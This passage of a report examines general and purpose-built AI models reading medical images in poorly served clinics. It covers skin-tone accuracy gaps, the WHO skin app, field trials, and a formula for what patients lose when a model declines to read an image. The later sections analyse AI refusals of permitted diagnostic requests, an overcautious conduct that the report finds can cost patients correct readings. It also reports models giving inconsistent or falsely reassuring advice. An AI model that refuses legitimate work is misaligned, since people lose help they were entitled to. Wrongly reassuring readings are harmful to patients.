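Gemini was much more accurate than ChatGPT on light and medium skin, but no more accurate on dark skin. The published totals imply that Gemini omitted the correct cancer from its list for at least 28 of the 48 patients with the darkest skin, and for at most 14 of the 49 with the lightest. It may still have listed a different cancer, which could lead to a biopsy where one is available. Newer models have become much more accurate overall, but these results show no sign that they have closed the gap between light and dark skin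 for cancers.

Skin tone may not explain all of this gap. The cancers on dark skin may have been rarer kinds, and Bhagwat and colleagues did not identify which diagnoses caused the difference. Telling the models the patient's skin type didn't significantly improve their accuracy. When the prompt gave ChatGPT a skin type from the opposite end of the scale, it dropped the correct cancer from its list in ten cases and added it in two.

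### How skin tone misleads a model

Inflammation looks red on light skin but often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI), as *CAMEO* (2026) explains. As a result, doctors underdiagnose eczema on dark skin or rate it as milder than it is. Models trained mostly on photographs of light skin can make the same error. A model that has learned to look for redness might mistake a spreading infection on a dark-skinned leg for a bruise.

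Pigmented lesions are difficult to read because their contrast with the surrounding skin depends on skin tone. A melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells, usually stands out against light skin, and a model may learn to treat that contrast as the warning sign. Melanomas on dark skin stand out less and often grow on the soles, on the palms or under the nails, and photographs of moles from light-skinned patients include few examples from these sites for a model to train on. Acne also leaves dark marks after it heals, almost exclusively on darker skin, and a model could mistake these for disease.

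The associations a model has learned between race and skin cancer could add to the problem. When Vohra asked about moles in older patients without attaching an image, GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis was melanoma for white patients and a harmless growth for Black patients.

Another possible cause is that models rely on different clues for different skin tones. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined whether a small general model, OpenFlamingo, used blue and purple markings on the skin as one of those clues. Adding worked examples to the prompt made this model more accurate on dark skin but less accurate on light skin, so a fix for one group can harm another.

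Unfamiliar diseases may be a bigger problem for image classifiers than unfamiliar skin tones. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, trained a classifier on images of skin cancers and growths, mostly on light skin. Its average accuracy across categories was 62% on images like those it was trained on, but 21% on SCIN, which mostly shows rashes and infections. Guessing among SCIN's seven categories would give 14%. On DDI, the gap between its best and worst skin-type groups was 14 percentage points, and it did worst on the lightest skin.

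The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and each skin-type group had only 55 to 77 test images. Kunwor and colleagues also tested classifiers rather than chatbots, and both image collections are American. Still, their results suggest that adding photographs of dark skin will not be enough to fix the problem if the new ones show the same diseases as the old.

### A test set from four African countries

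Gottfrois and colleagues assembled PASSION, a collection of photographs that includes both darker skin and the diseases African clinics commonly see. From 2020 to 2023, dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania used ordinary mobile phones to take 4,901 pictures of 1,653 patients, most of them with skin types III to VI. They diagnosed each patient by examining them in person and following up, which is better than judging from the picture alone.

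Gottfrois and colleagues trained a simple classifier on part of the collection and tested it on the rest. It sorted photographs into eczema, fungal infection, scabies and other conditions with an average accuracy of 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 72% for skin type III, 66% for IV, 70% for V and 73% for VI, so it did not fall steadily as skin got darker. Training a model on the right patients can apparently avoid most of the gap, at least for these common diseases.

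Training a classifier on patients from one place may not be enough for it to work well on patients from another. Classifiers trained on two of PASSION's three groups of patients averaged 61%, compared with 68% for those trained on the same number of images from all three.

Specialised chatbots have made some progress too. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) found that SkinGPT-4, a dermatology model, did worse on darker skin. SkinGPT-R1 was designed to reduce such gaps, but *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that it still scored only 41% on the group where it did worst.

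### An app for neglected tropical skin diseases

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists about a dozen neglected tropical diseases that affect the skin. They include scabies, leprosy, yaws, Buruli ulcer (a bacterial infection that destroys skin) and cutaneous leishmaniasis (a parasitic infection spread by sandflies), according to *Implementation of a marketing plan*. The field evidence on AI for these diseases comes from the WHO's Skin NTDs app, which uses purpose-built classifiers rather than a general model.

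The World Health Organization's Skin NTDs App uses two classifiers to read a lesion photograph uploaded by a health worker, according to Sall, Jockers and colleagues (2025) in *Potential of the World Health Organization's Skin NTDs App*. The first decides whether the photograph shows one of 24 common skin conditions or a neglected tropical disease. If it shows a neglected tropical disease, the second suggests which of 12 it could be. The second classifier has no option for "none of these", so it will name a tropical disease even if given a picture of acne. About 70% of the app's training images show dark skin, according to Quilter, Nyangacha and colleagues (2026) in *Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives*.

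In the main field test of the WHO Skin NTD App, 40 health workers in five Kenyan counties used the app in their ordinary work from June to October 2024 and uploaded 605 photographs. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Usability of the WHO Skin NTD App* (Carrion, Fuster Casanovas and colleagues, 2025) compared the app's answers with the joint diagnosis of three dermatologists. The app was right 78% of the time on neglected tropical diseases and 80% of the time on common conditions.

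Those figures probably overstate the app's accuracy on an average patient. A second summary of the test, *OP44 Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care* (Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues, 2025), reports that the 80% applies to diseases that had more training photographs. Neither summary specifies whether an answer counted as right only if the app listed the correct disease first.

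In the WHO Foundation's *Healing in Your Hand*, the WHO's lead for the app contrasts the 80% with the 20% to 40% of skin cases that family doctors without dermatology training get right. But the Kenyan test did not measure how often the health workers would have been right without the app.

Independent testing has so far concentrated on leprosy. Deps et al., in *Independent assessment of the WHO Skin Neglected Tropical Diseases application*, ran 423 photographs of confirmed leprosy cases through the app's classifier. Leprosy was among its first five suggestions for 85% of them, but this fell to 70% for unusual forms of the disease and for lesions inflamed by the body's immune reaction to it. The app's developers had measured 99.8% across all 12 diseases in their own tests.

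Allowing the app five suggestions out of 12 is a generous standard, since picking five at random would include leprosy 42% of the time. Every patient in the test had leprosy, so the test can't measure how often the app suggests leprosy for people who don't have it.

Quilter and colleagues interviewed 36 of the Kenyan health workers. Most used the app as an aid to their own judgement, but a few said they deferred to its answer. The workers also complained about wrong answers and needing an internet connection.

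### What nobody has tested

None of these studies tests a current general model on photographs of African or South Asian patients with the diseases common in their clinics. Such photographs exist in PASSION and in DermaCon-IN, which has 5,450 images from India. *Enhancing Skin Disease Diagnosis* (2024) also used 1,731 photographs of leprosy, Buruli ulcer, yaws, scabies and mycetoma (a deep infection, often of the foot) from a project in rural West Africa. A researcher with access to these photographs could run such a test in a few days.

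A harder study would have nurses or clinical officers diagnose patients first, then show the same patients' photographs to the model and compare both diagnoses with a dermatologist's examination and, where needed, a laboratory test. It would have to include people with harmless conditions to measure false alarms for leprosy.

Two studies of specialised apps will supply part of this evidence. Sall and colleagues planned to compare the WHO app with dermatologists on about 800 images from a hospital in Senegal. A larger trial, whose registration appears on Tundra Space, will follow 50 health workers and about 750 patients in each of Kenya, Ethiopia and Senegal. The workers will diagnose patients for a year without the SkincAIr app, then for six months with it. Any improvement could partly reflect the workers' extra experience, because no group will continue without the app for comparison.

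### Missing leprosy, or putting steroids on a fungus

A single accuracy figure gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. Leprosy often begins as a pale or reddish patch that looks like a fungal infection or eczema. Drugs can cure leprosy but usually can't restore nerves it has already destroyed. *Increasing Awareness and Early Detection of Common Skin Diseases in Indonesia* identifies late detection as an important factor in disability from leprosy. If a model mistakes the patch for eczema, the patient may lose feeling in a hand or foot before anyone reconsiders the diagnosis.

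The opposite mistake is to diagnose eczema when the patient has a fungal infection. The usual treatment for eczema is a steroid cream, which dampens the immune response. The cream may relieve the itching and redness of a fungal infection at first, so the patient keeps using it while the fungus spreads. The rash can also change shape, making it harder for the next health worker to recognise. Gottfrois and colleagues warn of a similar danger with impetigo, because steroids can help the bacteria grow.

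The steroid mistake is usually reversible, since the patient can stop the cream and take an antifungal, although long use can thin the skin. It also tends to become apparent within weeks, as the rash gets worse, whereas a missed case of leprosy can go unnoticed for years. But fungal infections are far more common, with 579 cases in PASSION compared with 189 for everything other than eczema, fungal infections and scabies. A model that often confused fungus with eczema could do a lot of harm overall, even though each mistake was fairly minor.

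Leprosy patches are often numb, which a photograph can't show but a health worker can check by touching the skin with a wisp of cotton wool. A chatbot could ask the worker to do this before naming a disease, but neither Bhagwat and colleagues' test nor Dolphin and Knowles's let the models ask anything.

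## Whether a reading changes what happens to the patient

Suppose a patient sends a chatbot a photograph of a pale patch of skin, and the chatbot correctly suggests leprosy. This does the patient little good unless they understand the answer, believe it and reach a clinic that stocks the drugs, and the drugs work before the disease destroys the nerves.

The losses multiply. Imagine 100 people with pneumonia that is visible on an X-ray, with invented success rates for each step:

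| Step | Share who get through | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the pneumonia | 70% | 70 |
| The health worker understands the answer | 90% | 63 |
| The health worker believes it and acts on it | 80% | 50 |
| The patient can get antibiotics | 70% | 35 |
| The antibiotics work | 80% | 28 |

Each percentage applies only to the patients who got through the previous step. Only 28 of the 100 patients end up with a correct reading and a treatment that works, even though no single step looks especially unreliable. Raising the model's accuracy from 70% to 90% would increase that number to 36, while making antibiotics available to everyone would increase it to 40.

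Even 28 is too high an estimate of what these patients would lose if the model declined, because some would have recovered without antibiotics and the health worker would have recognised some of the pneumonias without help.

### Correct answers that get lost in conversation

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the early steps with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of symptoms and imagined having them at home. They then listed possible causes and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

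| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming a condition.

When talking with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, largely because people often left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

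The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar messages, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

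An image might prevent some of these losses. A patient who photographs a rash doesn't have to describe it, but may still forget to mention a fever. The participants were also acting out a scenario and using models from 2024. Users may get better questions from newer models, but Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do. A developer would have to test a new model with real users to find out.

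### Tuberculosis software in Malawi

The best evidence on how image reading affects patient outcomes comes from software built for one disease. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an option for reading chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening programmes, although its effect on patients was still unknown. MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) measured that effect in a trial at a busy clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, reported in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*.

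Researchers randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a chest X-ray. A program called CAD4TB scored each X-ray for signs of tuberculosis. Patients with a high score gave sputum for a rapid laboratory test, and those who tested positive started treatment.

| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 473 | 492 | 497 |
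| Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days until treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Had untreated tuberculosis at day 56 | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Died by day 56 | 3 of 420 | 3 of 450 | 4 of 450 |

Patients in the X-ray group started tuberculosis treatment at almost three times the rate of those in usual care, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above one to nearly eight. The difference between the X-ray group and the group that had only HIV testing could easily be due to chance. Deaths and untreated tuberculosis were about equally rare in all three groups, and the trial was far too small to detect a difference in either. The researchers had expected 17% of patients to start treatment, but at most 3% did.

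The X-ray group also shows how many patients drop out between a reading and treatment. Of the 497 patients, 448 had an X-ray, and the software flagged 305 of them. Of those, 279 completed the sputum test, 12 had confirmed tuberculosis, and all 12 started treatment. The software raised about 20 false alarms for every confirmed case. Because the sputum test identified them, a false alarm meant the patient gave a sample instead of taking unnecessary drugs for months. A clinic that acted on a general model's reading without such a test would not have this protection.

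X-ray screening and HIV testing together cost about $20 more per patient than usual care, while HIV testing alone added under $4. Patients in both groups reported a better quality of life than those in usual care, but the X-ray group did no better than the HIV testing group over eight weeks. Earlier treatment could still prevent deaths or infections later on, but the trial was too short to measure that.

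### Faster results for eye patients in Rwanda

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices a problem. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial in which purpose-built software screened photographs of 827 patients' retinas and found that 275 needed a referral. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to be told either immediately or later, after a person had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those told later.

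The extra 12 patients per 100 seem to be due to the faster answer. A patient who is still at the clinic can ask questions and plan the trip, whereas a result that comes back weeks later may never reach them. If this also holds for X-rays, patients could be worse off when a model declines to read one, even if a remote radiologist later gives the same answer.

The difference only just reached statistical significance, and attending an appointment does not by itself save a patient's sight. Nearly half the patients who got an immediate answer did not attend. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six studies and found that attendance was 1.89 times as high with AI screening, although results varied greatly. In four of the six, the clinics also used the immediate result to encourage patients to attend, for example through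 counselling. The biggest gains came where clinics had switched from referring patients routinely to referring only those who needed it, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

Faster reading does little when the delay is somewhere else. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a United Kingdom test of software that moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The software did not significantly change how quickly patients moved through lung cancer diagnosis and care.

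### A language model in Kenyan clinics

General models have also been tested in outcome trials, but with text. Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o. It checks the clinical officer's notes as the officer types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several authors work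 at Penda or OpenAI.

A larger question is whether the tool improved the patients' care or only the notes. It prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, so a reviewer might see fewer errors even if the treatment was the same. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. Doctors at the clinics, who had examined the same patients and did not know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement.

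Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial in Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool slightly reduced failures, but the result was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, which rules out a large benefit in these clinics but not a small one. The study would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

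The tool had little room to improve care, because Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. A rural clinic without that support might gain more. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

These results may understate what a model could do with images. AI Consult works only from what the clinical officer has typed, so it can't detect a sign the officer missed, whereas a model given the X-ray has evidence beyond the officer's notes. In Abaluck and colleagues' study, feedback improved when the model received the symptoms noted by the doctor instead of those noted by the health worker, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups' plans.

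### No completed trial with images

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested whether patients in poorly served clinics do better when a general model reads their images. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models combining images and text are not yet widely used in healthcare. In some of the studies it reviews, non-expert doctors using such models read chest X-rays about as well as expert radiologists. But those studies used past cases, and accuracy may fall in ordinary practice.

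The closest thing to such a trial is in India. Google's *How Visilant is expanding access to eye care for India* describes how Visilant trained MedGemma, Google's small medical model, on 200,000 eye images so that health workers could screen for cataracts and other eye diseases with a smartphone. The company is starting a randomised trial that will compare the system with a full clinical examination. The trial will measure the system's accuracy, but it may not measure whether more patients get their sight back.

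A Brazilian trial of purpose-built software may give an answer sooner, although its main measure is also accuracy. General doctors in nine cities are reading chest films first without and then with a program called LuAna, according to *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* by da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues. The researchers expect to publish by January 2027.

### Harm after the answer

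A wrong answer can leave a patient worse off than no answer. A man with a small lung tumour who hears that his X-ray is normal may ignore his cough for another six months. If the model had declined, he might have stayed worried enough to come back. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was with or without a model, so a wrongly reassuring answer would lead many people to underestimate it even more.

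False alarms waste patients' time and money. In the bone tumour example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would wrongly flag about 950 people while finding 10 with a tumour. If about half the flagged patients went to a specialist, as in Rwanda, nearly 500 people without a tumour would travel unnecessarily, and about 5 of the 10 with a tumour would be seen. A wasted journey is a serious loss for a family that has to borrow the bus fare.

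Wrong advice can also lead health workers to prescribe the wrong drugs. The Nigerian health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's feedback, but the new prescriptions were no closer to the doctors'. No patient took a drug because of the model, since the doctors treated everyone independently. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctors', so having a person check the advice gave patients little protection.

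In Kenya, the bigger problem was that clinicians ignored good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians fully followed only 195. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore a warning were unjustified.

Even specialists have trouble knowing when to defer to an AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, although the AI alone did better than the radiologists did either way. A clinical officer with less training would probably find it even harder to tell a good reading from a bad one.

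Relying on a model may also weaken the skills of the person using it. Researchers in Poland studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors' clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

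The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compared two periods, and something else, such as the doctors' workload, could have changed between them. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the finding needs confirmation and that there is no established way to prevent the loss of skill.

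A clinical officer who has always struggled with chest films has less skill to lose, and might learn from the model instead. At Penda, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the first study, which suggests clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes. The danger of losing skill is greatest for competent readers in places with frequent power cuts, because they would have to go back to reading films alone during each outage.

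### How much a refusal takes away

Across a large group of patients, far fewer lose out from refusals than would have received a correct reading. In the pneumonia example, the model would have given 70 correct readings, but at most 28 patients would have been better off for them.

The same steps also limit the damage from wrong readings, because a health worker who ignores the model can't be misled by it. But a false alarm costs the patient money as soon as they set off for the hospital, whereas a correct one helps only if they get a treatment that works. Where drugs are often out of stock, patients lose many of the benefits but still pay for unnecessary journeys.

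A wrong "normal" reading takes treatment away only from patients who would otherwise have got it, so it does the most harm where a competent reader would have caught the disease. It does less harm where nobody else would have looked at the film, because those patients were less likely to be treated anyway. A correct "normal" can still help there, even though no treatment follows, if it saves a healthy patient a day's travel to hospital.

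## Estimating what patients lose when a reading is withheld

A correct reading can save a patient's life or a day's travel, and a wrong one can cost either. Whether patients lose or gain overall when a model declines depends on how these effects add up. A simple formula for the loss is:

$$L = N\,a\,\big[\,p\,(Se_m - Se_b)\,B\;-\;(1-p)\,(Sp_b - Sp_m)\,C\,\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of images the model declines |
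| $a$ | Chance that someone acts on a positive reading |
| $p$ | Prevalence of the disease among these patients |
| $Se_m$, $Sp_m$ | Sensitivity and specificity of the model's readings |
| $Se_b$, $Sp_b$ | Sensitivity and specificity of baseline care |
| $B$ | Benefit of acting on a true case |
| $C$ | Cost of acting on a false alarm |

The first product in the brackets is the benefit of the extra cases the model would have caught, and the second is the harm from the extra false alarms it would have raised. Withholding does net harm if the total is positive and protects patients on balance if it is negative.

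### Filling in the terms

Counting refusals can easily understate or overstate the readings patients lose. GPT-5.4 refused at most 2.7% of requests in the dental X-ray test, so 1,000 similar requests would produce at most about 27 refusals. But if a ministry drops its plan to use a model because of the developer's terms, patients lose all 1,000 readings and nobody records a refusal. A refusal also shouldn't count as a lost reading if the user rewords the request and gets an answer.

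Someone else would read some of the films that a model declines, but how soon they need to do so depends on the disease. A report after three days is usually soon enough for tuberculosis but may be far too late for a collapsed lung. When nobody reads a film, baseline care catches no disease and raises no false alarms, so its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%. If one film in five goes unread, baseline care catches four-fifths of the cases it would otherwise catch and raises four-fifths of the false alarms.

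Estimates of prevalence can be badly wrong. In the Malawian tuberculosis trial, for example, far fewer patients started treatment than the researchers had expected. The model may also decline an unusual mix of films, such as the blurred ones, and the clinic's overall prevalence is then the wrong figure to use.

The sensitivity and specificity of the model and of baseline care should be measured on the same films. No study has compared a general model with a non-specialist reader this way, so anyone making an estimate today has to take accuracy figures from separate studies or assume them.

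The chance of acting is hard to define because clinicians often treat tuberculosis without a positive test. Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, discuss a Ugandan study of people with HIV whose sputum had shown no tuberculosis under the microscope. Of the 90 who started tuberculosis treatment, 18 had a positive result from Xpert, a rapid genetic test, 22 had a negative result and 50 had not been tested with it. The loss formula should therefore count only the patients whose treatment the reading would change. If half of those whose tuberculosis a reader missed would start treatment anyway because of their symptoms, the loss from withholding a better reading is about half what it would be if every missed case went untreated.

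An estimate should measure the benefit of a caught case and the harm of a false alarm in the same unit, such as years of healthy life. But finding out whether withholding does net harm requires only their ratio, not their separate values.

### Treatment thresholds and net benefit

A doctor who treats a patient without being certain of the diagnosis implicitly uses that ratio. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good, when no further test is available. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* calls this the therapeutic threshold, or treatment threshold.

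If a patient has probability $p$ of disease, treatment brings an expected benefit of $pB$ and an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. The two are equal when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{C}{B}$$

A doctor with a threshold of 10% is willing to treat nine people needlessly to treat one who is ill, and so considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. An effective treatment lowers the threshold, because catching a case then does more good. A clinic that often runs out of the drugs should have a higher threshold.

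*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends the idea to patients who could have a test first. Below a "testing" threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat even after a negative result. The test can change the decision only for patients between the two thresholds, so patients outside that range lose nothing when a model declines to read the film.

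*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) uses the treatment threshold to score tests and prediction models. The score is called net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit}=Se\times p-(1-Sp)\times(1-p)\times w$$

Here $p$ is the prevalence, and $w$, which equals $C/B$, is the odds at the treatment threshold. With a threshold of 10%, $w$ is 1/9. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare $w$ to an exchange rate that converts false positives into true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cases in every 100 patients with no false alarms.

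Dividing the bracketed term in the loss formula by $B$ gives the model's net benefit minus that of baseline care. Vickers and colleagues also recommend comparing every test with intervening on everyone and with intervening on nobody. When a film would otherwise go unread, intervening on nobody may fairly describe baseline care.

### One thousand chest X-rays

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 50 of them have tuberculosis. A non-specialist reader with 65% sensitivity and 80% specificity would, on average, find 32.5 cases and raise 190 false alarms. A "sensitive" model with 80% sensitivity and 75% specificity would find 40 cases and raise 237.5 false alarms.

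If the sensitive model would have replaced the reader, withholding it means 7.5 more missed cases and 47.5 fewer false alarms. Withholding therefore does net harm only if a false alarm is less than about 0.16 (7.5/47.5) times as harmful as a missed case, which corresponds to a treatment threshold below about 14%. A clinic should want this model only if it would accept more than six extra false alarms to find one more case.

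A "cautious" model with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds only 25 cases but raises just 47.5 false alarms.

| Model withheld | Who reads the film instead | Cases found | False alarms | Withholding does net harm if the threshold is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | The non-specialist | 7.5 fewer | 47.5 fewer | below 14% |
| Cautious | The non-specialist | 7.5 more | 142.5 more | above 5% |
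| Sensitive | Nobody | 40 fewer | 237.5 fewer | below 14% |
| Cautious | Nobody | 25 fewer | 47.5 fewer | below 34% |

When the cautious model is withheld from a clinic with a reader, the clinic finds 7.5 more cases of tuberculosis but also raises 142.5 more false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, those false alarms are as bad as about 16 missed cases, so withholding the model does net harm.

Withholding the sensitive model loses more than five times as many cases when nobody else reads the film as when someone does. The threshold at which withholding it starts to do net harm hardly changes, because the reader and the sensitive model are correct for almost the same share of the people they flag, about one in seven. About one in three of the cautious model's positive readings are correct.

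Even a small share of unread films can account for much of the loss. If the reader gets to only four films in five, withholding the sensitive model means 14 more cases are missed, 8 of them in the films that nobody reads.

The result also depends heavily on prevalence. At 17% prevalence, Decroo and colleagues' estimate for the Ugandan patients, a clinic with a reader misses 25.5 more cases per 1,000 films and has 41.5 fewer false alarms when the sensitive model is withheld. Withholding the model therefore does net harm at any threshold below 38%. At 3% prevalence, it does net harm only below about 8%. The same refusal could therefore protect patients in a general clinic and harm patients in an HIV clinic, even if the model and the reader are equally accurate in both.

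Health workers' trust in the model can matter as much as its accuracy. If they always act on their own positive readings but ignore one in five of the model's, the sensitive model's detected cases fall from 40 to 32 and its false alarms from 237.5 to 190. These figures almost exactly match those of the reader working alone, so withholding the model would make no practical difference.

### Replacing the reader or adding to them

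The estimate so far assumes that the model replaces the person who reads the image. In a hospital with a clinical officer, the model is more likely to give a second opinion, and its effect depends on what happens when their readings differ.

Suppose the clinic follows up every patient whom either the officer or the sensitive model flags. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.20). Together they find 46.5 of the 50 cases but raise 380 false alarms. Without the model, the clinic would miss 14 more cases and raise 190 fewer false alarms, so withholding it does net harm only at thresholds below about 7%.

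A clinic could instead follow up only the patients whom both flag. It would find 26 cases and raise 47.5 false alarms, much like the cautious model on its own. Without the model, the clinic would find 6.5 more cases but raise 142.5 more false alarms, so withholding it does net harm at thresholds above about 4%.

The same model can therefore increase or reduce the number of cases found, depending on the rule the clinic chooses. It is also optimistic to assume that the officer and the model make errors independently, since a faint shadow is hard for both to see. If the model flags everyone the officer flags, following up everyone flagged by either gives the same result as replacing the officer with the model.

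Most clinics have no such rule, and the officer decides which reading to trust. An officer who is good at this could do better than either rule. In the trials with text models, though, health workers were poor at telling good advice from bad.

### What the threshold for tuberculosis is

Whether withholding the sensitive model does net harm depends on whether the treatment threshold is above or below 14%. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) found only five studies that had estimated this threshold for tuberculosis, and the estimates fall on both sides of 14%.

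In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, the intuitive treatment threshold was 52.5%. In a study of 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, it was 25.0%. Thresholds calculated from the likely outcomes of the disease and its treatment were mostly between 2% and 6%, though the Rwandan one rose to 11.9% when the calculation included cost and regret. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating, which would raise their intuitive thresholds.

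With a reader available and 5% prevalence, the effect of withholding the sensitive model at these thresholds would be:

| Treatment threshold | Source | Net effect per 1,000 films, in caught cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | Rwanda, calculated without cost and regret | Loss of 6.1 |
| 11.9% | Rwanda, calculated with cost and regret | Loss of 1.1 |
| 25.0% | South Asia, intuitive | Gain of 8.3 |
| 52.5% | Rwanda, intuitive | Gain of 45.0 |

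The gains in the last two rows are misleading because they depend on the clinic treating everyone with a positive reading. Only about one in seven of these people has tuberculosis, whether the reading comes from the model or the non-specialist. A clinician who wants to be 25% sure before starting treatment would not treat on such a reading alone, and would ask for a sputum test if the clinic had one.

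A false alarm then leads only to a sputum test for the patient, as in the Malawian trial. The relevant threshold is the probability of tuberculosis that justifies that test. De Rooij and colleagues report such thresholds from a study by Boyles and colleagues, in which clinicians decided what to do for hypothetical South African patients with HIV. For a stable outpatient who might have tuberculosis of the lungs, the treatment threshold was 74.5%, but the threshold for an Xpert test was only 6.2%. The highest test threshold for any group of patients was 8.2%.

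These are all below 14%, so withholding the sensitive model would do net harm in a clinic that follows each positive reading with an Xpert test. The calculation leaves out the cost of the test, and a clinic short of tests would need a higher threshold. If a clinic has no sputum test, withholding the model may well protect patients.

Treatment thresholds also vary with how ill the patient is. In Boyles and colleagues' study, the threshold was 79.6% for stable inpatients with HIV and 3.4% for unstable ones. Withholding readings could therefore harm the sickest patients and protect the others, and an average over both groups would not show this difference.

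Some patients need treatment whatever the film shows. With a treatment threshold of 12%, a non-specialist's reading could change the decision for patients whose probability of tuberculosis was between 4% and 24% before the reading. For the sensitive model, the range is 4% to 34%. The model's main advantage is therefore that it can clear more of the patients the clinic would otherwise treat as a precaution. A positive reading from the model raises the probability of tuberculosis no more than one from the non-specialist does.

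### Estimates from cancer

The Lancet Oncology commission that counted the world's radiologists also made a much larger estimate of what patients lose without access to imaging. In *Medical imaging and nuclear medicine*, Hricak, Abdel-Wahab and colleagues (2021) estimated that better access would prevent 2.46 million cancer deaths worldwide among patients diagnosed from 2020 to 2030. That is 3.2% of the 76 million deaths they expected from the 11 cancers they studied. The plausible range was 1.15 million to 4.07 million.

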